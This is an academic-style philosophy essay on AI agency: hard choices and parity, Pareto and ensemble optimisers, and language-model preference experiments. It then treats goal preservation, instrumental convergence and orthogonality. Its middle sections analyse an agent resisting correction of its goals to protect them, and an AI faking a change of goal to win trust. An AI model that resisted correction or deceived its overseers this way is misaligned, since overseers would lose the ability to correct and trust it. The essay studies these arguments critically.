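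Chang argues against incomparability by inventing a bad composer called Talentlessi. Michelangelo was plainly more creative than Talentlessi, so we can compare sculptors with composers, and it would be odd if we couldn't compare Michelangelo with Mozart. But a sculptor may be comparable with some composers and not others, so the example doesn't prove that Michelangelo and Mozart are comparable. The hotel room is better evidence, because if cheapness and comfort couldn't be compared, it would be hard to explain why a room should settle the choice when a small discount doesn't.

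The choice between these readings affects whether it is acceptable to decide by tossing a coin. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang says that nothing about the options themselves forbids a coin toss if they are uncertain, incomparable or indeterminate, but that something does if they are on a par. That may be right about careers, but it is hard to believe about flights. She does allow other grounds for tossing a coin, such as saving time, so an assistant with only a minute to book could still toss one. Parity and vagueness both imply that a single scale misrepresents the traveller, so optimisers have a problem on either reading.

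### Creating a reason by committing to it

In Chang's view, people can settle a hard choice rationally by creating a reason. *Artificial Intelligence and Agency* (Swanepoel and Corks, 2024) uses her example of a woman who must choose between becoming a trapeze artist and becoming a philosopher. She has weighed every consideration she can find, and they don't favour either career. By an act of will, she makes her secret love of sequins count in favour of the trapeze, which gives her more reason to join the circus than to study philosophy.

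Chang calls this commitment. It works only when a person's existing reasons don't settle the choice, so nobody can make robbery reasonable by committing to it. The alternative is to drift, which means intentionally taking an option without committing to it.

But there is no more reason to commit to the sequins of the circus than to the quiet libraries of philosophy, so a commitment seems to begin as a pick. It differs from ordinary picking mainly in its later effects. Someone who picked a tin of soup has no reason to buy the same brand next week, but someone who committed to the circus will turn down a philosophy scholarship that might once have tempted her.

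This is a problem for a behavioural test. Villiger points out that a person who commits to tennis over football will keep playing tennis, as if she had always preferred it, while a person who drifts may play either, as if she were indifferent. An observer who arrived after the choice could not tell commitment from an existing preference, or drifting from indifference. But an observer who had been there from the start might see that small improvements made no difference before the choice, and that a firm preference appeared after it without any new information. Commitment would then be a plausible explanation.

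### Weighted sums, Pareto methods and ensembles

Goodman argues that hard choices put a limit on AI. Machine learning requires an objective function, which reduces everything good and bad about a result to one number. Two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so no such function can represent parity. He concludes that AI can't resolve hard choices and shouldn't be asked to. His main example is a fair hiring program, for which three attractive standards of fairness generally conflict, and he thinks that only people can commit to one. The conflict doesn't prove that the standards are on a par, though, because one of them might be the best for hiring.

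Goodman is right that a single score for each option can't represent parity. But the number that a system optimises in training doesn't have to be a score for an option. Laitinen and Sahlgren imagine training a system on pairs of items that stand in any of Chang's four relations. If human judges labelled each pair with its relation, the training score could measure how often the system mislabelled a pair, and the system could learn to answer that two items are on a par. Laitinen and Sahlgren expect the data to be hugely complex, because nobody could work out the labels from separate scores for each item.

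Wang (2025), in *Can Machine Learning Agents Deal with Hard Choices?*, looks at how engineers build agents with several objectives, a field called multi-objective optimisation. The simpler of its two main methods multiplies each objective by a weight and adds the results, as the optimiser did with the flights. Each option then comes out better than, worse than or equal to any other, so a hard choice looks like an easy one or a tie.

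Pareto methods don't use weights. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The agent discards the dominated options and keeps the rest, called the Pareto front. It discards A because A+ dominates it, and keeps both A+ and B because neither dominates the other. This doesn't show that the agent has recognised a hard choice, because the front can include easy choices too. Suppose a flight with three nights on airport floors scores (8.2, 0). It is very slightly cheaper than A+, so nothing dominates it and the agent keeps it, although almost everyone would readily reject it. The agent can't distinguish this trade-off from a hard one. Wang calls this the identification problem.

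The most promising remedy, Wang thinks, is an ensemble, a group of optimisers that weigh the objectives differently. Where they agree, the choice is easy. Where they disagree, the agent has grounds for treating it as hard. Here are the flights under three weightings, with the rest of the weight going to comfort:

| Weight on cheapness | A (8, 2) | A+ (8.1, 2) | A with hotel (8, 5) | Three nights (8.2, 0) | B (2, 8) |
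|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.40 | 4.44 | 6.20 | 3.28 | 5.60 |
| 0.5 | 5.00 | 5.05 | 6.50 | 4.10 | 5.00 |
| 0.6 | 5.60 | 5.66 | 6.80 | 4.92 | 4.40 |

All three members prefer A+ to A, the flight with the hotel room to B, and A+ to the three nights on the floor. They disagree about how A+ compares with B. Together they produce the same pattern as the traveller, although each is an ordinary optimiser and could not produce it alone.

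The result depends on the range of weights, which somebody has to set. If the weights on cheapness ran only from 0.499 to 0.501, every member would prefer A+ to B and the choice would no longer be hard. If they ran from 0.1 to 0.9, even the hotel room would not make all the members agree.

Rankings can also disagree because the model is confused about a fact. Chawla and colleagues, who found that several rankings often predict a language model's choices better than one, saw this when they asked about city populations. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among American cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, when Denver is 19th. An agent that treated every internal disagreement as a conflict of values would ask its user to settle a factual question like this by making a personal commitment.

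### Resolving a hard choice

An agent that identifies a hard choice still has to resolve it, which Wang calls the resolution problem. The agent can pick an option, but no known technique lets it deliberate and change its own goals until one option is better, as people do. An ensemble could vote, but that would rank the options again. Two of the three members above prefer A+ to B, so the vote would give the same answer as the original optimiser.

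Chang wants the machine to recognise the hard choice and hand it to a person. In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang*, a February 2026 interview, she compares an AI that settles such choices for us to well-meaning parents who want their child to become a doctor. The career may be a good one, but the child has lost the chance to decide who to be. Wang doubts that this solution is enough in many settings. Bringing in a person suits a travel assistant, which can message its user, better than a driverless car that has to brake or swerve.

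Some hard choices stop being hard when examined more closely. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) presents a formal model in which an agent refines its values without finding a common measure for them. Suppose the traveller realises that by "comfort" she mostly means arriving rested, and then learns that the direct flight leaves at four in the morning. The cheap flight might then be better on both price and comfort. An assistant can help by asking what she means by "comfort" and looking up the departure times. If the flights are still on a par once the facts and values are clear, someone has to commit or pick.

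### How machines break ties

Swanepoel and Corks argue that the ability to break ties by creating reasons is a hallmark of agency, and that AI lacks it. They examine ensembles of neural networks that vote on what a photograph shows. If the votes for "dog" and "cat" are equal, engineers have four kinds of remedy:

- Logic: assume the animal is a dog if dogs were more common in the training data.
- Mathematics: add up how confident the networks were, or find the most similar picture whose label is known.
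- An arbitrary rule: follow the network with the lowest index number.
- Chance: draw a random number.

None of these creates a reason. Swanepoel and Corks contrast them with a human manager choosing between two equally good job candidates. They say she exercises her agency to the fullest when she decides to count one candidate's membership of a debating club as a reason to choose that candidate.

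The comparison is weaker than it looks. The photograph shows either a dog or a cat, so a tied vote reflects ignorance about which it is, and it would be absurd to will a reason to call the animal a dog. The hiring example does involve a choice, but the rejected candidate could fairly complain that debating had nothing to do with the job. A lottery would treat both candidates better. The candidates are also supposed to be equally good, and Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser would say that we can only pick between equally good options.

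Even if creating reasons is a mark of human agency, agency in the basic sense doesn't depend on it. A dolphin that takes one of two equally good routes is still pursuing its goal.

### A weaker instrumental test

As stated so far, the instrumental test assumes that an agent's goals rank all of its options. Sen's distinction suggests a weaker version, in which a system passes if it never chooses an option that its goals rank below another available one. Suppose a user wants a cheap and comfortable trip but hasn't said how much extra they would pay for comfort. The weaker test doesn't predict whether the assistant will choose A+ or B. It does predict that the assistant will choose A+ over A, which is the same flight at a higher price, so an assistant that chose A when A+ was available would fail.

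This version of the test is easier to pass by accident. A system whose goals ranked no options would pass whatever it did, as would one with a flat utility function. The observer therefore has to write down in advance which pairs of options the goals rank, and include enough pairs that a system that chooses carelessly would fail.

A series of acceptable choices can also end badly. Suppose the assistant swaps A+ for B, then B for A. Neither swap gives it a worse option than the one it holds, but it ends up with the cheap flight at the higher price. This resembles the money pump, but an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid it. *There are no coherence theorems* suggests a policy of never taking an option worse than one the agent turned down earlier. After giving up A+, the assistant can keep B but must refuse A.

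The policy requires memory, so a deployed system might pass the test with its booking history and fail without it. The policy can also mislead an observer, because an assistant that holds B and refuses A seems to prefer B, even though it could have taken either A or B if it had never held A+. Running the trial again from the beginning would show that it has no such preference.

Uncertainty creates a stranger problem. Suppose another flight, C, scores 4.9 on both values, so that all three members of the ensemble give it 4.9. They differ on whether A is better than C, and on whether B is. But a coin toss between A and B is worth 5 under every weighting, so all three rank the toss above C. The assistant would therefore rather toss a coin than book C, although it prefers neither result of the toss to C. A principle called Negative Dominance rules this out. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative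 Dominance* (2023) proves that an agent whose preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options must violate either this principle or the independence axiom. This is a real problem, but people who can't rank their options face it too, so it hardly seems a reason to deny that a booking assistant is an agent.

### Language models and hard choices

Developers use numerical scores to train a language model, but the model doesn't work from a list of weighted objectives when it writes a reply, and it need not score its options. So the arguments about objective functions, weighted sums and Pareto fronts don't apply directly to an assistant built on a language model. Only experiments can show whether such an assistant can recognise a hard choice.

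Training may still teach a model to rank options that can't be ranked. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises developers for generally making people state a preference between two alternatives, without letting them answer that the two are incomparable. Giving a model principles in ordinary language avoids numerical weights, but *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that the model still has to weigh the principles against each other in each case. For example, a model told to save money but keep the user comfortable must weigh the two when choosing a flight.

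Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested whether four models, all since superseded, could tell when a person's stated preferences do not settle a comparison. In one task, the models were given a person's ranking of single items and had to compare two bundles, neither of which was better item by item. All four almost always favoured the bundle with the best single item, even when it contained only that item and the other contained twenty. They rarely mentioned that this was an assumption.

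GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B also made the opposite mistake, often declaring two items incomparable when a chain of stated preferences connected them. Offering "not enough information" as an answer helped Gemini 2.5 Pro identify cases where the preferences left the ranking open, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet then gave that answer even when the ranking was settled. These tasks involve missing information, so they don't show how the models handle parity, but a model that fails to identify missing information will probably fail to identify parity too.

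Letting a model answer that neither option is better doesn't solve the problem. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that many models consistently replied "Depends" or "Equal Preference" when they could give a neutral answer about concrete scenarios, but those replies may just be a cautious habit of speech.

The small-improvement argument provides a better test because it can distinguish indifference from parity. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) notes that Savage already worried about how to separate indifference from incompleteness. An observer could offer an assistant A and B many times, in both orders, and then replace A with A+. The discount should make the assistant choose A+ almost every time if it is indifferent between A and B, but should change little if A and B are on a par. The observer would also have to check that the assistant chooses A+ over A, since otherwise it may not have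 noticed the discount.

Mazeika and colleagues report that when GPT-4o had to choose between a car and a sum of money, it always picked whichever came first. When they reduced the sum, it consistently picked the car. They interpret this as indifference between the original options, which is reasonable if the reduction was small. But a large enough reduction would also lead GPT-4o to pick the car if the original options were on a par.

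It is harder to test whether a language model could commit to an option in Chang's sense. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers stopped models at many points in their reasoning and made them name an action. The preferred action changed six times on average before it settled. In 753 decisions, the written reasoning contained an explicit commitment to an action, and in nearly all of them the preference had settled before that commitment, typically about 500 tokens (short pieces of text) earlier. So if an assistant writes "I'll take the direct flight, because comfort matters more here", that sentence probably didn't make comfort matter more, though something it wrote earlier might have.

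An assistant could also save a note that comfort comes first and follow it on every later trip. The note would have the lasting effect of a commitment and stop the assistant from switching back and forth. Chang would deny that it was a commitment, since she holds that machines can't make commitments for us. This may not matter much for a travel assistant, because both the trip and the commitment belong to the user, so the assistant should ask the user before it writes the note.

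## Whether an instrumentally rational agent may change its final goals

A saved note that the user puts comfort first would change what the travel assistant books on later trips, but it need not change the assistant's final goal. If that goal is to give the user the trips she wants, the note only records one of her wishes. An instruction to sell as many hotel rooms as possible, whatever the user wants, would replace the goal. Philosophers disagree about whether giving up a final goal makes a system instrumentally irrational.

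### Changes that leave the final goal alone

An agent often has to change its beliefs, plans and instrumental goals to pass the test. An assistant would fail if it kept trying to book the seven o'clock flight after the airline had cancelled it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) also expects an intelligent agent to change its subgoals routinely as it learns more.

A final goal can also be conditional. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) mentions an agent that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. A proof would change what the agent does but not its utility function, which covered both cases from the start.

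People are harder to interpret because they often don't know exactly what their final goals are. Someone who seems to have changed a goal may only have learned more about it. But Bostrom thinks people do sometimes change their final goals willingly. For example, someone who doesn't particularly like children may decide to have one, expecting that they will come to value the child for its own sake.

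### The argument for keeping a final goal

Suppose an agent's only final goal is to make paperclips, and it considers switching to thumbtacks. It expects these results:

| Option | Paperclips | Thumbtacks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the goal | 100 | 0 |
| Switch to thumbtacks | 5 | 100 |

The agent hasn't switched yet, so it judges both options by the number of paperclips. Keeping the goal is worth 100 and switching is worth 5, since thumbtacks count for nothing. Miller and colleagues state the general rule that a rational agent should change its utility function if and only if it expects the change to produce a better result by its current utility function.

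Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would, among other tendencies, protect their utility functions unless someone explicitly counteracted this. Bostrom calls this tendency goal-content integrity and includes it in his instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some instrumental goals are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He considers goal-content integrity in a sense even more fundamental than survival. A program that can copy itself need not preserve any particular copy, as long as some copy still has the goal.

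The argument also gives the agent a reason to stop others from changing its goal. If there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will switch it to thumbtacks, it expects (0.9 × 100) + (0.1 × 5) = 90.5 paperclips, so it should be willing to give up as many as 9.5 to remove the risk. This worries people in AI safety because an agent with a badly chosen goal would have a reason to resist correction.

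Gallow, a philosopher who has used decision theory to examine instrumental convergence, finds that instrumental rationality creates a bias towards preserving desires. But a bias allows exceptions, and even supporters of the preservation argument accept some.

### When the present goal favours a change

Sometimes an agent can achieve more of its present goal by giving that goal up. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) imagines a paperclip-maximizing agent kidnapped by a more powerful AI that can read its code. The captor orders the agent to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the agent refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If the agent obeys, the captor will build and maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the agent rewrites its goal. Häggström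 notes that causal and evidential decision theory both recommend obeying. Functional decision theory, a newer and more controversial rival, apparently doesn't, and its supporters developed it partly to make agents immune to this kind of blackmail.

An agent can also change its goal to win trust. In a game that Miller and colleagues describe, an AI promises to reward Alice if she helps it. Suppose it can make 100 paperclips alone and 160 with her help, but rewarding her would reduce the total to 150. Alice expects the AI to break its promise once she has helped, so she refuses. If the AI visibly makes keeping promises one of its final goals, Alice helps and it ends up with 150 paperclips instead of 100. The change has to be visible because Alice can respond only to what she observes. The AI would end up with even more paperclips if it could fool her into believing it had changed, so she has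 good reason to demand evidence that is hard to fake.

Bostrom adds three more exceptions. An agent may want to satisfy or frustrate other agents' preferences about its goals. It may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming motivated by compassion. Finally, storing or processing part of its utility function may use more resources than that part is worth.

The storage exception matters for agents with several final goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that even if self-preservation helps with one of an agent's goals, it may not help with the whole set. Likewise, preserving one goal may not help with the whole set. Suppose an agent values a paperclip at 1 and a thumbtack at 0.1. With both goals, it makes 60 paperclips and 50 thumbtacks, worth 65 in all. If deleting the thumbtack goal freed enough computing power to make 80 paperclips, worth 80, the agent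 would do better by its present values to delete it.

A series of changes that each look worthwhile can still defeat the original goal. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser that forms an alliance with a thumbtack maximiser. To commit to the alliance, both adopt a goal that weights the two products equally. Suppose the paperclip maximiser expects 120 paperclips from the alliance and 100 alone. A powerful third agent then threatens war unless both allies come to love thumbtacks and hate paperclips. If war would leave 40 of each product, and surrender would produce 300 thumbtacks and no paperclips, war scores 40 under the shared goal and surrender scores 150. The former paperclip maximiser therefore surrenders and comes to hate paperclips.

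The agent could have prevented this by giving itself a strong aversion to any later change that would be a loss by the standard of its original goal. But its ally might then have trusted it less, since an agent that stays loyal to its old goal has not fully committed to the new one.

### The timing problem

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) object to the preservation argument itself. They argue that instrumental rationality, which they call means-rationality, doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish it from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality, because Bostrom wants it to cover agents with almost any goal.

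In one of their examples, slightly simplified, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal and never finish the wall. She knows this but doesn't press the button. She paints on the first day, while she has the goal, and doesn't paint on the second, when she no longer has it. They argue that she therefore never fails to take a required means to a goal she has.

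Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and doesn't predict that AI systems will abandon their goals. Southan claims only that abandoning a goal is not instrumentally irrational. If that is right, the paperclip agent may have a good instrumental reason to keep its goal, but it would not be instrumentally irrational if it switched to another.

### Complying by giving up the end

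The timing problem fits well with one way of understanding means-end coherence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two formulations of the requirement:

- Narrow scope: if you intend an end and believe you will achieve it only if you intend a certain means, you are required to intend that means.
- Wide scope: you are required to intend the means, give up the end or give up the belief.

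The narrow version has a problem with bad ends. Suppose a ruler intends to stay in power and believes he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. The narrow version requires him to intend the murder. If people ought to do what rationality requires, then he ought to intend the murder simply because he intends to stay in power. Philosophers call this problem bootstrapping. The wide version avoids it because the ruler can comply by giving up his intention to stay in power.

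By the same reasoning, an agent that believes it must buy wire to make paperclips can comply with instrumental rationality by buying the wire or by giving up the goal of making paperclips. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* reports an objection that the two options are not equivalent. Someone who gives up an end seems to escape the requirement rather than comply with it, much as someone who leaves a club stops owing its fees without having paid them.

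That criticism of the wide version is fair, but it gives little support to goal preservation. If the agent gives up its goal of making paperclips, the narrow version no longer requires it to buy wire either. Both versions allow an agent to give up an end unless keeping that end is itself a means it has to take.

An agent may also be unable to give up an end, even though the wide requirement permits it. If a developer has locked an assistant's goal, and the assistant can't change its belief about the means, it can comply with the requirement only by taking the means. Such an assistant would keep its goal because of the lock, not because of its instrumental rationality.

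### The switch as an act

The obvious objection to the timing argument is that Marian acts irrationally on the first day. She still wants to paint the wall, but she doesn't press the button, which she must do to finish it. Southan and colleagues, who call this the delay objection, reply that it is normally irrational for an agent to ensure that it will lack the means it needs later, as Marian would if she threw away tomorrow's paint. But they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because by the time the agent fails to achieve the goal, it no longer has that goal.

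A critic in an online discussion of the paper answered that instrumental irrationality is failing to take the necessary means to a goal, rather than failing to achieve it. On this view, Marian has already failed to take the necessary means by the end of the first day.

The encyclopedia's definition of incoherence supports the critic. On the first day Marian meets all three of its conditions: she intends to finish the wall, believes she will finish it only if she intends that day to press the button, and doesn't intend to press it. In the encyclopedia's example, a doctoral student who doesn't yet intend to submit her final paperwork isn't incoherent, since she may trust that she will intend it when the time comes. Marian can't rely on a later intention in this way, because she knows that tomorrow she won't care about the wall.

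Someone who gives up the goal on the first evening is harder to fault. Once she stops intending to paint the wall, she no longer meets the first condition, so she may never meet all three at once. The timing argument therefore seems to work for an agent that drops a goal, but not for one that keeps a goal while knowingly letting it lapse later.

A defender of goal preservation can still reply that an agent drops a goal while it still has it, and so should assess dropping it by that goal. If the paperclip agent has to edit a file to change its goal, for example, editing the file is an option worth 5 paperclips, and leaving it alone is worth 100. People seldom give up an ambition in this way. They may just stop intending to pursue it, and it is less clear that this is an act they should first have assessed as a means to the ambition.

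### The forum debate about what a goal is

Much of the online discussion was about what it means to have a goal. In one example, Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. She abandons the goal on Monday night and declines a slice on Tuesday. A reader counted one failure, because on Monday she could foresee that she would turn the cake down. Southan counted none, because eating cake was no longer her goal by Tuesday.

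The two of them were applying different standards. Several readers took it for granted that a rational agent scores the whole future by its present values. Let sₜ be the state of the world at time t, and Vₜ the agent's values at that time. If the present is time 0, such an agent maximises the expected value of:

V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + V₀(s₃) + …

An agent with this objective has an obvious reason to protect its goal. It also has to look ahead, because if it counted only the next moment, it wouldn't care whether it still wanted paperclips afterwards. Another conceivable agent judges each moment by the values it will hold then:

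V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + V₃(s₃) + …

One reader pointed out that this second agent would want to give itself very easy goals. It might stop making paperclips and adopt the goal that the sun should rise. Adding values from different utility functions also requires a common scale, which expected utility theory doesn't provide.

Southan denied relying on either formula. For Southan, a goal is an end that an agent intends to bring about, and giving it up need not satisfy anything because it frustrates no goal the agent still has. Another reader replied that people don't normally call something a goal if the agent doesn't mind losing it. This objection has some merit, since most of us would be surprised if someone who really wanted a blue wall felt no reluctance to stop wanting one. But that reluctance may come from human psychology rather than from instrumental rationality.

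Gandhi, whom the readers use as a comparison, would surely refuse to become someone who wanted to murder people. But if he refuses because he thinks murder is wrong, his reason is moral, and Bostrom's thesis is supposed to apply to agents without morality. An agent with well-being might have self-interested reasons to keep a goal, but the thesis is also meant to cover agents without well-being.

By the end, one critic had restated the argument for goal preservation with the added premise that AI systems will plausibly judge the future by their present values, because people roughly do and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't. Southan found this plausible but noted that it is narrower than the original thesis, which was meant to hold even for minds quite unlike ours. This seems the right resolution, because whether an agent protects its goals depends on what those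 goals are about, and instrumental rationality alone doesn't settle that.

### Whether intelligence leads to better goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, approach goal change differently, by criticising an argument that AI could wipe out humanity. The argument's premises are that superintelligent AI could escape human control and that any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon think the two premises are plausible only if they use "intelligence" in different senses. A system that escapes human control would need general intelligence, an enhanced version of what people have. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching given goals.

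Müller and Cannon argue that a general intelligence could examine and revise its goals. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that this was a pointless way to live. Anyone who denies that a superintelligent system could do the same would have to say that it couldn't reflect on its goals, that it could but wouldn't, that it would never revise them after reflecting, or that it wouldn't act on the revised ones. People sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones, so Müller and Cannon think the burden of proof is on those who deny that the system would.

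They also quote a remark by Vassend that nothing in the formal theory prevents an agent from updating its utilities while keeping its probabilities fixed. That is true, but the theory doesn't specify when the agent should update them. Evidence of a strike gives the travel assistant a reason to lower the probability that the flight will be on time, but expected utility theory has no comparable guidance on when arriving on time should matter less.

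Häggström accepts that a superintelligent AI could reflect on its final goals and would act on whatever goals it had afterwards. He is unsure how often it would reflect, but he thinks it would rarely or never revise a final goal except in cases like the kidnapper's ultimatum. An AI whose final goal is to maximize paperclips would need a criterion to decide whether ecosystems are a better goal, and its only criterion is the number of paperclips.

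Häggström applies the same reasoning to moral beliefs. Müller and Cannon ask why an AI built to win at Go should be able to work out that killing everyone would help it win, but not that killing everyone has negative utility. Häggström replies that it can consider both thoughts. But if "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the second thought is false, and a more intelligent system should be better at rejecting false statements. If the phrase means more suffering or more broken commandments, the system can agree that the statement is true and still not care.

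The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why an AI built to maximise paperclips couldn't recognise that ecosystems were worth more than paperclips by some deeper standard. Häggström answered that an AI that switched goals for this reason would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. Miller and colleagues reason similarly about wireheading, in which an agent tampers with the internal gauge of its success instead of pursuing what the gauge is supposed to measure. They say that such an agent's final goal must always have been a high reading on the gauge.

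This answer could be given for any change of goal. If every revision shows that the agent had a different goal from the start, no final goal can ever change, and the preservation argument becomes true by definition. This is the same mistake as crediting a rock with the goal of doing whatever it does. The remedy is again to write down the goal in advance, which here means accepting that the agent may later abandon it.

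Häggström admits that his answer is somewhat circular because it assumes that stable final goals of this kind are possible. He would give up most of his argument if three controversial claims were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that learning them would compel it to act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order and is sceptical of it.

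Most agents with interesting lives have more than one goal, so they may have less demanding ways to revise one. A reader quoted in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid* suggests that ethical reasoning weighs some of our desires against others and can't create new ones. On that view, a person who gives up counting sand might be acting on a love of company that she already had. Müller and Cannon's human examples would then be real cases of people revising their goals, but they wouldn't show that intelligence alone could lead an agent whose only desire was for paperclips to change its goal.

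### Forbidding and permitting revision

If the instrumental test scores every option, including a change of goal, by the agent's present utilities over the whole future, it rules out most changes of goal. The paperclip agent then fails if it knowingly switches to thumbtacks, unless the switch would lead to more paperclips, for example because of a threat or a bargain. If the test requires only that an agent's intentions and beliefs fit together at each moment, the agent can drop its goal and still pass. It would fail if, like Marian, it kept the goal but refused a step it knew to be necessary. Anyone who applies the test should say which version they are using, because the same switch can pass one and fail the other.

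Neither version of the test can distinguish a good change of final goal from a bad one. Suppose one travel assistant's final goal is to earn as much commission as possible, and it switches to getting its users the trips they want. Another assistant makes the opposite switch. Each change is a loss judged by the old goal and a gain judged by the new one. If the test judges the switch by the assistant's present utilities, both assistants fail unless the switch serves their old goals. If it requires only coherence at each moment, both may pass.

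Nearly everyone would say that the first assistant had improved and the second had got worse. To justify that judgement, we need a reason to prefer one final goal to another, and instrumental rationality doesn't supply one.

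## How final goals can be revised for reasons

An agent revises a final goal for reasons when something counts in favour of the new goal and the agent adopts the goal because of it. If a corrupted file or a developer's update made the travel assistant stop pursuing commission, that change would not be a revision. If the assistant would have switched goals whatever it had learned about its users, then what it learned does not explain the switch.

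An agent can also have a reason to switch goals that has nothing to do with the merits of the new one. Häggström's kidnapped AI gave up its goal in exchange for a mountain of paperclips, and would have adopted a love of thumbtacks just as readily on the same terms. Before we say that the travel assistant improved, we want it to have seen something in the new goal that made it worth pursuing. Many philosophers doubt that reason can show an agent that a final goal is worth pursuing.

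### The Humean challenge

The doubt goes back to David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who thought that reason serves our desires and cannot set them. Bertrand Russell held a similar view, in a passage that Schmidtz quotes in *Choosing Ends* (2008). Reason, he wrote, is about choosing the right means and "has nothing whatever to do with the choice of ends". The challenge to goal revision runs as follows:

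1. A reason to drop a goal has to come from something the agent already cares about, or it could not move the agent.
2. If it comes from another goal, the agent was pursuing the first goal only for the sake of the other, so the first was not final.
3. If it comes from no goal at all, the agent changed without a reason.

The second step is weak because an agent can have several final goals. A woman who loves climbing may give it up when her daughter is born because it is too dangerous. She stops for the sake of another goal, but she never climbed for her daughter's sake or to serve any other goal, so climbing was a final goal all along.

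A Humean can reply that she probably still wants to climb and is only acting on a stronger desire. That may be true of her, though some people in her position stop caring about climbing altogether. The challenge is harder to meet for an agent with a single final goal, or for an agent's highest-ranked goal.

### Making a vague end precise

Aristotle wrote that we deliberate about means and not about ends. Kolnai (1962), in *Deliberation is of Ends*, took the opposite position. David Wiggins argued that Aristotle's own theory allows deliberation about ends, because something can serve an end in two ways. It can help to bring about a settled end, as a cloak helps someone keep warm. It can also count in itself as achieving the end, or part of it, as a week in the mountains counts for some people as a good holiday. A traveller who wants a good holiday has to decide what would count as one before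 she can look for flights.

In his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, Henry Richardson asks how someone can make a vague end more precise without being arbitrary. He answers that they should look for the version of the end that best fits all their other ends. For a woman planning a trip, "a good holiday" might mean seeing six cities or coming home rested. If she also wants to spend time with her small daughter, who hates trains, the restful version fits better. She didn't reach this answer by searching for means, since she had no precise end for a means to serve, or by deducing it from a rule. Richardson also uses worked examples to answer sceptics who say that ordinary people never deliberate about their ultimate ends, showing how they could.

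Schmidtz doubts that this kind of deliberation is about the end itself. Someone can deliberate about whether to wear a maroon tie without asking whether to wear a suit. Likewise, the traveller decided what a good holiday would be but never asked whether to want one. This objection is fair for small cases, but it has less force when the end is as vague as "a successful life". A man who at twenty took that to mean wealth, and at fifty takes it to mean having raised his children well, has changed nearly everything about his end except the words he uses for it.

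Even so, the method requires an agent to have other ends that the revised end can fit, and an agent that wanted only paperclips would have none. Elijah Millgram's dissertation, *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning*, describes another way that one end can give us reason to revise another. Learning what the objects of our desires are really like can show us that they are incompatible, and reason then requires us to revise something. Someone who wants to be a war correspondent and to have a calm home life may discover in her first year on the job that she can't have both.

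### Choosing an end in order to have one

Schmidtz tries to meet the challenge using only means and ends. In his example, a teenager named Kate has no idea what to do with her life, but she wants a career to devote herself to. She settles on surgery and later practises it for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her teenage goal a maieutic end, after the Greek for midwifery, because she achieves it by giving birth to another end. Becoming a surgeon is therefore a final end that she chose for a reason.

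Schmidtz argues that people can choose an end for one reason and pursue it for another, so Kate need not be practising surgery as a means to having a career. Schmidtz himself may have cultivated a love of writing partly because it would help him get a university job, but it would be odd to conclude that he must stop wanting to write when he retires. If Kate had become a surgeon only for prestige, she would lose her reason to operate once she stopped caring about prestige. Her goal of settling on a career also disappears, as soon as she achieves it, but she still has a reason to operate.

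Some ends serve this purpose better than others. Kate enjoys playing jazz guitar, but her friends find her playing intolerable, so the guitar will never give her the sense of competence that medicine does. Bob, another of Schmidtz's characters, would have less to live for if he spent his life taking drugs, because they would weaken his ability to care about anything.

All these comparisons appeal to a further end, finding something to live for, and a Humean will ask where that end comes from. Schmidtz answers that people with something to live for are more likely to survive, and that survival is an end biology gives us at the start. Survival later becomes worth having for the sake of the ends we have found. He thinks this circle is harmless because the starting point is like a launching pad that we leave behind.

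Schmidtz's account does show that ordinary means-end reasoning can lead someone to a new final goal. But the story of the kidnapped AI shows this too, since the AI's old goal also gave it a reason to acquire a new one. Schmidtz himself says he has shown only that ends can be rational as choices, not that they can be rational in themselves. His account also depends on a need for something to live for, which a machine may lack. A paperclip maximiser, for example, has no reason to look for such a thing because its existing goal already gives it plenty to do.

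### Authority over one's ends

Followers of Immanuel Kant question whether instrumental reason could stand alone. In *The Myth of Egoism*, Korsgaard (1999) considers someone who ought to see a dentist. Suppose that whenever a person failed to take the means to an end, we said he had either misunderstood the situation or not really wanted the end. Nobody could then violate the principle of taking the means to one's ends. The principle would only describe how people behave, and "you ought to see a dentist" would be a prediction about what the man would do if he better understood the condition of his teeth.

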